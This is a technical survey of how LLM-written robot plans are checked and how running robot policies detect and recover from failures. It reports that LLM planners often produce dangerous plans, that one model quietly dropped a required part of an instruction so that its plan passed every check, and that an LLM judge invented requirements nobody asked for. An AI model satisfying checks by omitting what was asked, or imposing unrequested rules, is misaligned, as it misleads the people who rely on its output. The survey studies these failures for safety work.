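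For example, a plan might contain "grab the knife" followed by "grab the lettuce". Both actions require empty hands. The agent's hands are empty at first, so the first action is valid, but it leaves the agent holding the knife, so the validator rejects the plan at the second action.

This test proves that the plan works in the modelled kitchen. Plans written by language models come with no such guarantee, so *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) checks every plan with the validator VAL and discards those that fail. The proof applies to a real kitchen only if the definitions and the initial state are right and every action has its stated effect, so it can't rule out a tomato slipping from the gripper.

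The reason a plan was rejected can also guide its repair. In *EvoPlan* (2026), the language model receives the failing action and its unmet precondition, then edits the plan. If the plan mentions an object the robot has not yet observed, the robot explores, updates its description of the scene and resumes the search.

Validators can detect latent failures if somebody writes the hazard into the rules. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this with conditional effects in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. In one of their examples, putting a knife on a table adds to a danger counter if a child is nearby. A plan counts as safe only if the counter is still at zero at the end. A rule about cutting lettuce on a contaminated board could be written the same way.

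The researchers tested 23 language models on 1,044 difficult tasks without telling them the danger rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, though nearly a fifth of its working plans were dangerous. A validator that checked only whether a plan reached the goal would have passed all of these dangerous plans.

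Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of tasks a model completes safely, S, is close to F × I. F is the share of tasks for which the model finds a working plan, and I is the share in which it avoids danger, whether or not the plan works. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while I ranged only from 38% to 57%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

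### Leaving the search to a classical planner

A language model can also translate the task into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical search program. Any plan the program finds is valid for the description it received, so the method depends on an accurate translation. Sakib and Sun (2025), in *STAR*, note that classical planning also assumes a fully observable and deterministic world, an assumption that does not hold in a kitchen.

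The weak point is translating the task into a formal planning problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for physical machines, cites results for GPT-4o on the Planetarium benchmark. A parser could read 96.1% of the model's PDDL problems and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. GPT-4o is an old model, and for GPT-5 the survey cites a case study in which the syntax was usually correct but the accuracy of the meaning remained unresolved.

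Better tools do not necessarily catch these errors. *PDDLCoder* (2026) lets a language model run a syntax checker and a classical planner on its draft, then revise the draft using their error reports. This feedback can reveal a syntax error or an unreachable goal, but not that the translation omitted the requirement for clean lettuce, because the planner can solve that version of the task too.

Lu and colleagues tried LLM+P, a system of this type, with GPT-5.4 in SIMMER's kitchen, and it produced no usable plan for any of the 100 tasks. They attribute this to constraints that the translation could not capture. STAR avoids long translations by converting a recipe one action at a time. Sakib and Sun report that language models do this very accurately, but a description of a single action may omit what an earlier action did to the board.

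### Rules about order

Some requirements concern the order of events, and temporal logic can express them with operators such as "always" and "until". Let c mean that raw chicken touches the board, v that the robot cuts vegetables on it, and w that the robot washes it. The rule for the board is then:

G(c → (¬v W w))

G means "always", and W means "until, if that ever happens". Whenever raw chicken has touched the board, the robot must not cut vegetables there until it has washed the board.

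*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) explains how a computer can check such a rule by turning it into a finite state machine. Three states are enough for this rule: clean, contaminated and violated. Step 8 moves the state machine from clean to contaminated, step 13 moves it back, and step 15 changes nothing, so the plan passes. Without step 13, step 15 moves the state machine to violated, which it can never leave. The plan would then fail even if the board were washed after dinner, whereas a check of only the board's final state would pass it.

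Temporal logic can also expose impossible requests. Li and colleagues describe Lang2LTL, which translated navigation commands for a four-legged robot into temporal logic. It interpreted 52 commands correctly, including 12 that were impossible to satisfy, which the planner rejected. A system that wrote control code directly produced acceptable results for only 23 of the 52 and did not detect the impossible ones, though it handled reworded commands better.

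A check of this kind proves that the modelled plan obeys the rules someone has written. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) objects that this requires listing every safety condition in advance. The right rule can be hard to choose even when the machine is simple. Li and colleagues report that sabotaged factory programs that never finish would have satisfied an obvious safety rule for a valve. Similarly, a salad robot that never starts would satisfy a rule against cutting lettuce on a dirty board.

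Feedback from a formal check can lead a language model to drop part of an instruction. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), an instruction required two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. After the checking tool reported a collision, the model sometimes sent the trucks one after the other. The new plan was safe and passed every check, but no formal rule required the trucks to drive in parallel, so nothing signalled the omission.

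### A trial in simulation

Instead of reasoning about a plan, a robot can try it in a simulated copy of the room. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, automated the process:

1. The robot scans the room and builds a map of the objects.
2. Software finds or generates a 3D model of each object, and a language model predicts which skills apply to it.
3. The simulator runs the plan and returns an error message if a precondition is false.
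4. A separate language model, the judge, compares the room before and after and labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe.
5. The planner revises the plan, for up to five rounds of feedback.

One test plan for putting a mug in the refrigerator had a one-armed robot pick up the mug first. The simulator rejected the next step, opening the door, because it requires a free hand. People judging the plan can easily miss this error because they have two hands.

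Over five tasks with five runs each, feedback raised GPT-5's planning success rate from 24% to 88%, GPT-5 Mini's from 8% to 48% and GPT-5 Nano's from 0% to 12%. Success means reaching the goal in the simulation, so these rates do not measure how well the plans would work on the real robot.

In one study that Li and colleagues cite, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Tests done without the real machine can be far more misleading than that. Replaying recorded data appeared to support one controller for robotic endoscopy, but all 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop.

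A successful simulation shows only that the plan worked in the simulated copy of the room. In *PerceptTwin*, an object missing from the robot's map is also missing from the simulation, and slicing an object changes its written description but not its shape. *Verify2Act* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned model that predicts the outcome of each candidate step. The model can predict that a step's precondition is false. However, it was trained on data from a digital twin in which blocks move to their targets without an arm, so it saw no examples of arm collisions, such as an elbow hitting a refrigerator door.

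### Missing facts and missing rules

All these checks, including SIMMER's, cover only what their model of the world represents. Lu and colleagues use the cake without baking powder as an example of a latent failure, but the final inspection in their pseudocode would not find it, and the pseudocode does not compare the finished dish with the recipe. A plan "without failures" could therefore produce the wrong dish, so the 17% for the best model may be too high.

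A language model acting as judge can use general knowledge to catch some errors that a simulator's preconditions miss. In PerceptTwin, the judge flagged a robot's use of a knife within about 0.75 metres of a person, although the preconditions contained no such rule. It could do this only because the map included the person's position. General knowledge would not reveal, for example, that a guest is allergic to the walnuts in the dressing. A judge can also invent requirements. It twice rejected a block tower for not being inside a box, although the instruction did not ask for this.

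Plan checks also do not cover how the arm will carry out the plan. Li and colleagues cite a study of learned policies in RoboCasa, a simulated household environment, in which 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

### Do SIMMER's results apply to robots with feedback?

The models in SIMMER planned from a complete written description and received no feedback, whereas a robot observes the results of its actions. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by returning the state of the kitchen to GPT-5.4 after every step. With ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and acting, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan. But latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and 10% of plans were free of failures, compared with 13% without feedback. According to the researchers, latent failures rose because the feedback contains no signal about them and the extra actions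 create more chances to cause them.

That feedback was still text, whereas *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models fresh camera images after each action in 161 simulated household tasks with 388 safety risks. Some hazards become visible only during the task, such as a stained plate inside a closed cabinet. The benchmark checks that the robot wipes the plate before putting an apple on it, because the final scene would look just as clean if the robot wiped it afterwards.

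In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models given camera feedback still completed many tasks unsafely. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 88.0% of the tasks but only 25.8% safely, and GPT-5.2 completed 78.0% but only 28.0% safely. These results support SIMMER's main finding in a setting closer to a real robot, though the tests were still in simulation and used models older than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

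Models completed many more tasks safely when the prompt listed the exact safety conditions. In *IS-Bench*, GPT-4o's rate rose from 33.8% with a general reminder about hazards to 67.5% with the list. A prompt to reason about risks step by step made models act more carefully but lowered their average task success by 9.4 percentage points.

Sima and colleagues gave the robot a lasting record of objects and their states, rules that trigger when the next action would create a hazard, and advice on removing the hazard. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, safe completion rose from 18.4% to 48.7%, and overall task success rose slightly. The rules came from a list of safety principles, so the robot again had help knowing what to look for. When the researchers instead rebuilt the record from the current images at every step, safe completion fell to 40.0%, partly because a running tap disappeared from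 the record once it was out of view. Contamination is even harder to track because it may not show in any image, so the robot has to remember what has touched the board to keep the lettuce safe.

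## How a running machine detects that it is failing

A plan that passes every check can still fail once the robot starts to move. If the lettuce slips out of the gripper at step 3 and falls back onto the refrigerator shelf, the loss may go unnoticed until step 14, when there is no lettuce to wash.

The oldest way to detect such failures is to compare what a step should have achieved with sensor readings. Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute, worked this way. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes its execution monitor. For each point in a plan, the software made a list of facts, called a kernel, that had to be true for all the remaining steps to work. During execution, the monitor looked for the latest point in the plan whose kernel matched the robot's current model of the world, and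 the robot continued from there. If no kernel matched, the robot needed a new plan.

A kernel includes the precondition of the next step and any conditions that later steps need but no step in between supplies. Before step 8, cutting the chicken, the precondition is that the chicken is on the board and the knife is in the gripper. The kernel also requires the lettuce and tomatoes to be on the counter. If someone takes the tomatoes away, a kernel check detects it at step 8, while a precondition check detects it only at step 14. If the lettuce falls back onto the shelf, the latest step whose kernel still matches is step 3, so the robot picks the lettuce up again.

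Learned control policies usually come without written preconditions and effects, so newer monitors look for other evidence that something is going wrong:

| Evidence | Input | Score | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Camera images and a description of the step | A vision-language model's verdict | Anything that leaves no visible trace |
| Internal activity | Numbers inside the control policy | Output of a small network that has learned from past successes and failures | Failures unlike those it has learned from |
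| Disagreement | Successive action chunks | The gap between overlapping movements | Steady pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Unfamiliarity | Images or the policy's internal numbers | Distance from training data or successful runs | Failures in familiar scenes |

### Judging images

A VLM can compare images from before and after a step and decide whether the step worked. Ready-made VLMs have been trained on few robot failures, because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure from successful ones. In a simulator, the researchers' software altered the robot's movements so that the gripper stayed open, closed beside the object, took the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place. They could not alter the movements in recordings of real robots, so they changed the instruction so that it no longer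 matched the images, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. They also deleted, reordered and altered steps in written plans. This produced a balanced dataset of about 36,000 examples.

The real-robot part of this dataset consists of successful movements paired with the wrong description or the wrong final image, and contains no slips or collisions. The training still carried over to real failures. The researchers trained Guardian, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, on the dataset, and it judged finished steps correctly 77% to 86% of the time on three sets of real images it had not seen. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without this training, scored 77% to 80% on the same sets.

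Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per check on a data-centre graphics chip when it writes out its reasoning first. A version trained on written reasoning that answers directly takes 0.68 seconds and is only two percentage points less accurate on finished steps. The format of the camera images had a larger effect on accuracy, which rose from 74% to 83% when the model received each view as a separate image instead of all views combined into one.

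Accuracy on stored images does not show whether a judge helps a robot finish its work. Pacaud and colleagues therefore connected Guardian to a real UR5 arm, which put food into a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half of the attempts, a person moved or swapped objects during the task. After an alarm, the robot could try again up to three times. These are the totals over the three tasks:

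| Judge | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| The same VLM without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained judge helped a great deal when a person interfered but seems to have made results worse when nobody did. The drop from 34 to 28 could be chance, though it fits the researchers' explanation that this judge was poor at telling successes from failures and so interrupted steps that had worked.

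Guardian can't stop an arm halfway through a step, because it needs the image from the end of the step. It may also miss something that happened during the step, such as a knife touching raw chicken and then returning to its place. It can also misinterpret the final image. In one published example, it reported that the robot had grasped a plate when the gripper had missed.

### Reading the control policy

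A VLA computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns a camera image into a movement. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) plotted these for a VLA running ten simulated household tasks. When the VLA was failing, its activations tended to land in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. In one run, they stayed outside this "failure zone" until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

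SAFE uses a probe, a small network that reads the activations of the vision-language-action model (VLA) at each step and outputs a failure score. The probe learns from whole runs marked as successes or failures. It adds less than a millisecond to each step because the VLA computes the activations anyway.

The researchers tested SAFE with several VLAs in simulation and with a Franka arm on 13 real tasks, collecting 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each real task. They held some tasks back from training to test the probe on new ones. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, one version of SAFE averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, where the best competing method reached 74%. That version's results on new tasks ranged from 73% to 85% depending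 on the VLA and the simulator.

ROC-AUC does not penalize a monitor whose score rises only long after the robot has dropped an object. In SAFE's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. But Gu and colleagues compared alarms with failure times they had marked by hand and concluded that SAFE can detect failures early and potentially before they happen.

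Detecting the moment of failure more accurately may require better labels. If the robot works normally for twenty seconds and then drops the bowl, SAFE's training treats all twenty seconds as failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this blurs the boundary between normal and failing behaviour. Their detector first learns from rough labels, which software computes from signs in the robot's movements such as freezing, erratic motion or a sudden change of plan. People then mark the moment of failure only in the runs where the detector is least certain. Ma, Liu and Zhu report that this method improves detection of both failed runs and the moment of failure for three VLAs.

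Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, drew almost the opposite conclusion. To train their probe, VLA-TuG, they label every step before the failure as a positive example and discard everything after it. They reason that a detector must learn from the steps before a bowl is dropped to predict the drop, because training on the aftermath teaches it to recognise a bowl that has already been dropped. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn which scenes are difficult, which gives a useful warning but is different from detecting a mistake.

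VLA-TuG was tested on two VLAs with 228 simulated tasks and 8 real ones on a Kinova arm. Gemini 3.5 Flash used the videos to mark when each failure became apparent, for about one cent per failed run. The score below is the share of failures that set off an alarm at or before that moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor whose alarms were unrelated to failure would score about 20% or less.

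| Test | Familiar tasks: VLA-TuG / SAFE | New tasks: VLA-TuG / SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 policy | 75.1% / 75.5% | 47.9% / 34.9% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T policy | 70.5% / 74.1% | 47.4% / 51.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9% / 64.6% | 40.2% / 40.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0% / 64.7% | 47.0% / 41.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8% / 62.5% | 39.0% / 30.1% |
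| Real arm | 47.6% / 44.5% | 25.8% / 25.1% |

VLA-TuG's advantage over SAFE is clearest on LIBERO-X when the skill itself is new. But both probes lose much of their ability to predict failures when the task is new, and on the real arm they do little better than chance. VLA-TuG's lead on the real arm also depends on the exact failure times, because SAFE overtakes it if those times shift one second later.

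The choice of labels explains part of VLA-TuG's advantage. On new LIBERO-X skills, labelling every step of a failed run as failure, as SAFE does, lowered VLA-TuG's score from 39.0% to 21.6%. The labels made less difference on LIBERO-10. Podolinsky and colleagues also tested FailureSpot, which scored only 20% on new LIBERO-X tasks. This result is weak evidence against FailureSpot because they had to rebuild the method from its description, and their measure does not count an alarm that comes just after the failure.

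VLA-TuG also identifies a likely type of failure. It takes 0.12 milliseconds per step, compared with 54 milliseconds for the GR00T policy. Each action chunk in LIBERO-X lasts 400 milliseconds, so the score is ready before the robot carries out the chunk.

### Disagreement between action chunks

Many VLAs plan further ahead than they act. A policy may predict ten movements, execute the first five, take a new observation and predict another ten. The last five movements of the first prediction then cover the same period as the first five of the second. If the policy is working properly, the two predictions should roughly agree over that period.

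Sentinel, a monitor by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), applies this idea to many possible chunks at once. Each time the policy plans, Sentinel samples a set of chunks and measures how much it differs from the previous set. This sampling takes a lot of computation for a large VLA. Gu and colleagues found that producing ten chunks instead of one slowed one VLA by a factor of 1.5 and another by a factor of 2.2.

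*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only the chunks that the policy already produces. Suppose the old chunk would put the gripper 30, 32 and 34 centimetres from the refrigerator at the next three moments, and the new chunk would put it at 30, 29 and 28. The gaps are 0, 3 and 6 centimetres, which average 3. VLA-FAIL divides this average by the 2 centimetres that the new chunk covers in the same period, which gives 1.5. A given gap therefore counts for more during slow, precise work than during a fast movement. The monitor then averages over the three directions of space.

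A policy can also change its plan for good reasons. If two tomatoes are within reach, it may start towards one and then switch to the other. VLA-FAIL therefore smooths the score, so that each new value contributes a tenth and the previous score nine tenths. A single change of plan then barely affects the score, but repeated changes raise it. The method does not work for policies that produce one movement at a time or finish each chunk before planning again, because their planned movements don't overlap.

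This kind of monitor does not detect a policy that is confidently wrong. Suppose that at step 3 the policy mistakes a cabbage for the lettuce. Each new image shows the cabbage where the policy expected it, so each new chunk continues the previous one. The disagreement score measures only how consistent the policy is, so it stays low while the robot carries the wrong vegetable to the counter. For the same reason, Seligmann and colleagues write, VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or one that ignores its instruction.

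Such failures can be common. Among the 1,258 failed LIBERO-X runs that Podolinsky and colleagues analysed, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% and chose the wrong destination in another 12%. Sentinel's disagreement score reached only 22% to 29% on new tasks in LIBERO-X, by the measure in the table above. Wrong goals can't fully explain this poor result, because with the same policy on LIBERO-10 they caused only 11% of failures, yet the disagreement score did even worse, at 18%.

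Sentinel pairs its disagreement score with a vision-language model that monitors the video. Such a model compares the scene with the instruction, so it can detect, for example, that the robot is holding a cabbage when the instruction called for something else.

### Distance from familiar data

A monitor can also measure how unusual the current situation is. This doesn't require examples of failure, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect.

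FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several such measures. One of the best uses a network trained to turn random noise into typical summaries of camera images from successful runs. During operation, the network runs in reverse and turns the summary of each new image into noise. Unfamiliar images produce noise with unusually large values, and the size of those values is the score. FIPER (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on familiar images. The copy is poor on unfamiliar images, so the copying error is the score. FIPER combines this score with a measure of how widely the policy's possible action chunks vary.

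VLA-FAIL adds a simpler measure to its disagreement score. It passes the training data through the VLA once, which takes about an hour, and records the average activations μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. During a run, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of the current activations f:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single number f with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is ((f − μ)/σ)². A value three standard deviations from the mean therefore scores 9, however much the number normally varies.

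All these measures share a weakness, because new situations are not always failures. A robot may handle a blue salad bowl well even if the bowl is unlike anything in its training data, and it can drop a tomato in a kitchen it has seen many times. Gu and colleagues argue that treating everything new as a failure makes little sense for a VLA, whose purpose is to handle new tasks. In their simulations, the score of FAIL-Detect's noise-based measure fell from 80% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones, even after they adapted it to also learn from failed runs. The SAFE probe they compared it with fell only from 81% to 78%.

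VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the disagreement or the distance is too large. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. They measured precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures that set off an alarm), and combined them over all thresholds into a score with a maximum of 1. The score averaged 0.94 across the six tasks with X-VLA and 0.77 with π0.5.

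The researchers' averages do not fully support their conclusion that only the combination of disagreement and the distance measure works reliably across tasks. Disagreement alone did as well as the combination with X-VLA and better with π0.5, where it scored 0.83. Adding the distance measure can speed up detection, however. The researchers scored detection time from 0, for an alarm at the very start of a failed run, to 1, for no alarm. On simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks with X-VLA, the combination scored 0.18 and disagreement alone 0.27, but there was no such gain with π0.5.

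This scale does not use the moment of failure, which is hard to define for a robot that may drop a block, pick it up and carry on. VLA-FAIL's timing results therefore cannot be compared with VLA-TuG's. Running both measures increased computing time by 1.3% for π0.5 and 2.2% for X-VLA.

### Turning a score into an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the monitor interrupts good runs, but raising it too far causes missed failures. Researchers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past successful runs to limit the false-alarm rate.

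Suppose the salad robot has made nine good salads. The monitor's highest score in each run, in ascending order, was:

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.55

The owner accepts a false-alarm rate of α = 20%. With n successful runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. Here n = 9, so k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.38.

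If the next successful run is like the other nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds 0.38 only if it ranks first or second, which has a 2 in 10 chance.

A stricter limit requires more runs. For 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the rule sets an infinite threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm. The smallest number of runs that works for 5% is 19, and the threshold is then the highest of the 19 scores. Seligmann and colleagues set their threshold from 20 successful runs per task with a 5% limit, so a single odd run could raise it. On a block task with X-VLA, every alarm VLA-FAIL raised was correct, but it detected only 52% of failures. The distance measure alone detected 7%.

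SAFE changes the threshold during the run because normal scores may differ between the start and near the end. VLA-FAIL keeps one threshold throughout because some of its tasks vary too much in length.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, and with a 20% limit on false alarms would detect about 20% of failures. The guarantee also applies to the average over many runs and many sets of calibration data, so a robot could have few false alarms when cutting and many when pouring.

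Above all, it assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the statistics. This is reasonable if the robot keeps making the same salad in the same kitchen. If the owner moves house, the monitor's scores may rise in every run, including the good ones, and the false-alarm rate can exceed 20% without any warning.

### Limiting missed failures as well

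SAFE guarantees only a limit on false alarms, as does SAFECAST, a probe that Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues published in 2026. Podolinsky and colleagues set targets for both VLA-TuG's maximum false-alarm rate and the minimum share of failures it must detect before or as they happen.

A method called Learn then Test chooses the monitor's alarm threshold using both successful and failed runs. It tests 181 candidate thresholds. For each one, it calculates how likely results as good as those observed would be if the threshold broke one of the targets, and it accepts the threshold only if such results would be very unlikely. The chance that at least one accepted threshold breaks a target is at most 10%. With 80 successful runs and a 20% limit on false alarms, a threshold passes only if it causes at most 6 false alarms, although 20% of 80 is 16. If no threshold passes, the method reports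 that the monitor cannot meet the targets.

The researchers compared this with ordinary conformal prediction in 14 trials on LIBERO-X. The joint method's targets in this table are at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detections:

| Method and false-alarm limit | Trials with a threshold | Familiar tasks: false alarms / early detections | New tasks: false alarms / early detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
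| Joint control, 20% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% / 58.1% | 15.5% / 37.0% |
| Conformal, 20% | 14 of 14 | 19.2% / 72.9% | 37.2% / 61.8% |
| Conformal, 10% | 14 of 14 | 9.3% / 53.4% | 15.6% / 35.3% |

On familiar tasks, joint control met both its false-alarm limit and its detection target in all seven trials for which it found a threshold. On new tasks, neither joint control nor conformal prediction has a guarantee, because the runs are no longer exchangeable. Joint control still met its false-alarm limit in five of the seven trials and its detection target in four. Conformal prediction with the same 20% false-alarm limit met it in only three of 14 trials, and its average false-alarm rate nearly doubled.

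However, joint control did not make the monitor better at telling failures from successes. Conformal prediction with a 10% limit gave almost the same results on both new and familiar tasks. Joint control performs better at a nominal 20% mainly because it sets a much stricter threshold than 20% suggests. Its advantages are that it also gives a figure for missed failures, and that it gives no figure when there is too little evidence.

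The method often returns no threshold. With a 10% limit on false alarms, it found no usable threshold in any of the 14 trials. Each trial on the real arm had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration, too few to certify a useful pair of targets.

The two targets together also give a minimum probability that an alarm is correct. If a share π of runs fail, the monitor detects at least a share β of failures, and its false-alarm rate is at most α, this probability is at least:

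πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Roughly 58% of the LIBERO-X calibration runs failed. At that failure rate, if a detector catches at least 35% of failures (β) and raises an alarm in at most 20% of successful runs (α), at least 71% of its alarms should be correct. For a robot that fails in only 5% of its runs, the same targets guarantee only that about 8% of alarms will be correct.

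## When an alarm is worth acting on

Whether a robot should act on an alarm depends on what it would do in response, as well as on the monitor's accuracy. A false alarm does little harm if the robot responds by taking another photograph of the cutting board, but far more if it throws away a half-made salad and starts again.

Suppose a robot fails in a share F of its runs and succeeds in a share S. If acting on alarms rescues a share r of the failures but spoils a share h of the runs that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by rF − hS. Landeg and Tambe (2026) use this identity in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* to show that when a policy rarely fails, spoiling even a small share of its good runs can outweigh the rescues. On one set of simulated tasks, a policy succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its good runs would lose more successes than rescuing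 every failure would gain.

The change is positive only if F is greater than h / (r + h). Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this condition on software agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent would fail, based on its steps so far. The critic was very accurate, with a ROC-AUC of 94%. But when its warnings made one agent undo its last action and try again, the agent's success rate on a set of questions fell from 64% to 38%.

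The same critic helped slightly in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents usually failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued about 12% of failures but caused about 56% of would-be successes to fail. The break-even failure rate is therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding a warning message raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

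The probability of failure also does not show whether intervening would help. Two attempts to make a salad may each have a 60% chance of failing, one because the pan is too hot and the other because there is no lettuce. Turning down the heat would help only the first. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, trained a predictor on the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. In ALFWorld, this cut regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice, from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening made less difference.

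### The last useful moment

An alarm can also be correct but too late. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured the last moment when an emergency stop could still save an object that a robot arm was carrying on a flat tray at full speed. They replayed each failed run and triggered the stop halfway to the moment when the object fell. They then tried later stops if the object stayed on the tray and earlier ones if it fell, until they found the deadline. They did this in simulation and, with much more work, on a real arm.

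Their scoring counts an alarm after this deadline as a false alarm, even if the object then falls. In 254 real runs, about 94% of the alarms from their best-performing version were correct and early enough. The average alarm came 93% of the way to the deadline. The researchers treat 100% as ideal because it interrupts the work as late as possible, but an alarm that late would leave no margin for a slow brake.

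Slowing down was also a useful alternative to stopping. In one run, the object would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a 1.2-second movement. When the arm slowed down in proportion to the predicted risk, it delivered the object in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

The deadline comes earlier if the robot needs time to work out a response. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated mobile robot whose policy issues 50 movements at once, enough for about five seconds. A monitor predicts what the cameras should show if the movements are working and compares this with the new images. After an alarm, the policy replaces the remaining movements. This takes about 0.3 seconds, during which the robot continues with the old ones.

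CheckVLA counts an alarm as timely only if the new movements can begin while at least one of the tested repairs can still restore success. The monitor gave a timely alarm in 78% of the disturbed runs that would have failed, with false alarms in about 5% of good runs. However, a single repair rescued only 17% of failing runs, and it caused 2.8% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail.

With repeated repairs allowed, the robot completed 56% of disturbed runs if each repair was instant, 48% if it took 0.3 seconds and 31% if it took one second. Waiting for the next chunk gave 34%, so a one-second repair was worse than no early repair. Severe disturbances were easier to detect but harder to repair; 42% were recoverable, compared with 90% of light ones.

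### RESCUE: trying several responses from the same moment

PREFAIL finds the deadline for one response, and CheckVLA finds it for several ways of rewriting the same chunk. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, compared different responses throughout a run:

1. A policy attempts a task in a simulator, and software saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
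2. The software restores a saved state and lets the policy continue. It does this at least four times, with small random changes to the arm's movements so that the outcomes can differ.
3. From the same state, it also tries a fixed recovery script. The arm freezes, lowers and releases whatever it may be holding, then pulls back before the policy resumes.
4. The researchers estimate each response's chance of success within the time left. If either has at least a 50% chance, the state is recoverable.

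The recoverability horizon is the last recoverable checkpoint. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so a checkpoint with two successes in four attempts does not count as recoverable.

The experiment used two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO tasks. It covered 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 continuations, or branches, from saved states. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable checkpoint:

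| Policy and test | Failed runs | Policy simply continues | Recovery script, then policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisy movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, noisier movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first test, the robot could recover from 34 of the 66 failures if it could choose either response. The script made matters worse in both tests with noisy movements. For π0.5, it rescued the same number of runs but moved the median horizon earlier, from step 90 to step 70. This is likely because the script uses 20 to 30 of the 220 available steps and can make the robot drop an object it was holding properly.

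Recovery also depends on which policy takes over. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed policies in difficult situations taken from failed runs. On one simulation platform, policies recovered in only 15–20% of the situations they had caused themselves, while other policies recovered in 58–70% of the same situations. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of switching, because the researchers selected situations that the first policy had already failed to resolve.

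A robot can lose the chance to recover before anything looks wrong. In RESCUE's first test, the median horizon, the point after which recovery was no longer possible, was step 44 when the policy simply continued. Where the robot later dropped an object, the horizon typically came 34 steps before the drop. Most alarms came after the horizon, but this alone is weak evidence against the monitors, because alarms at random times were also too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

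A failure can even become recoverable again after a period when it was not. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 failures more closely, the script's chance of success rose and fell significantly during 8 of them. PREFAIL's search would be unreliable in such cases because it assumes that every stop before the deadline works and every later one fails.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

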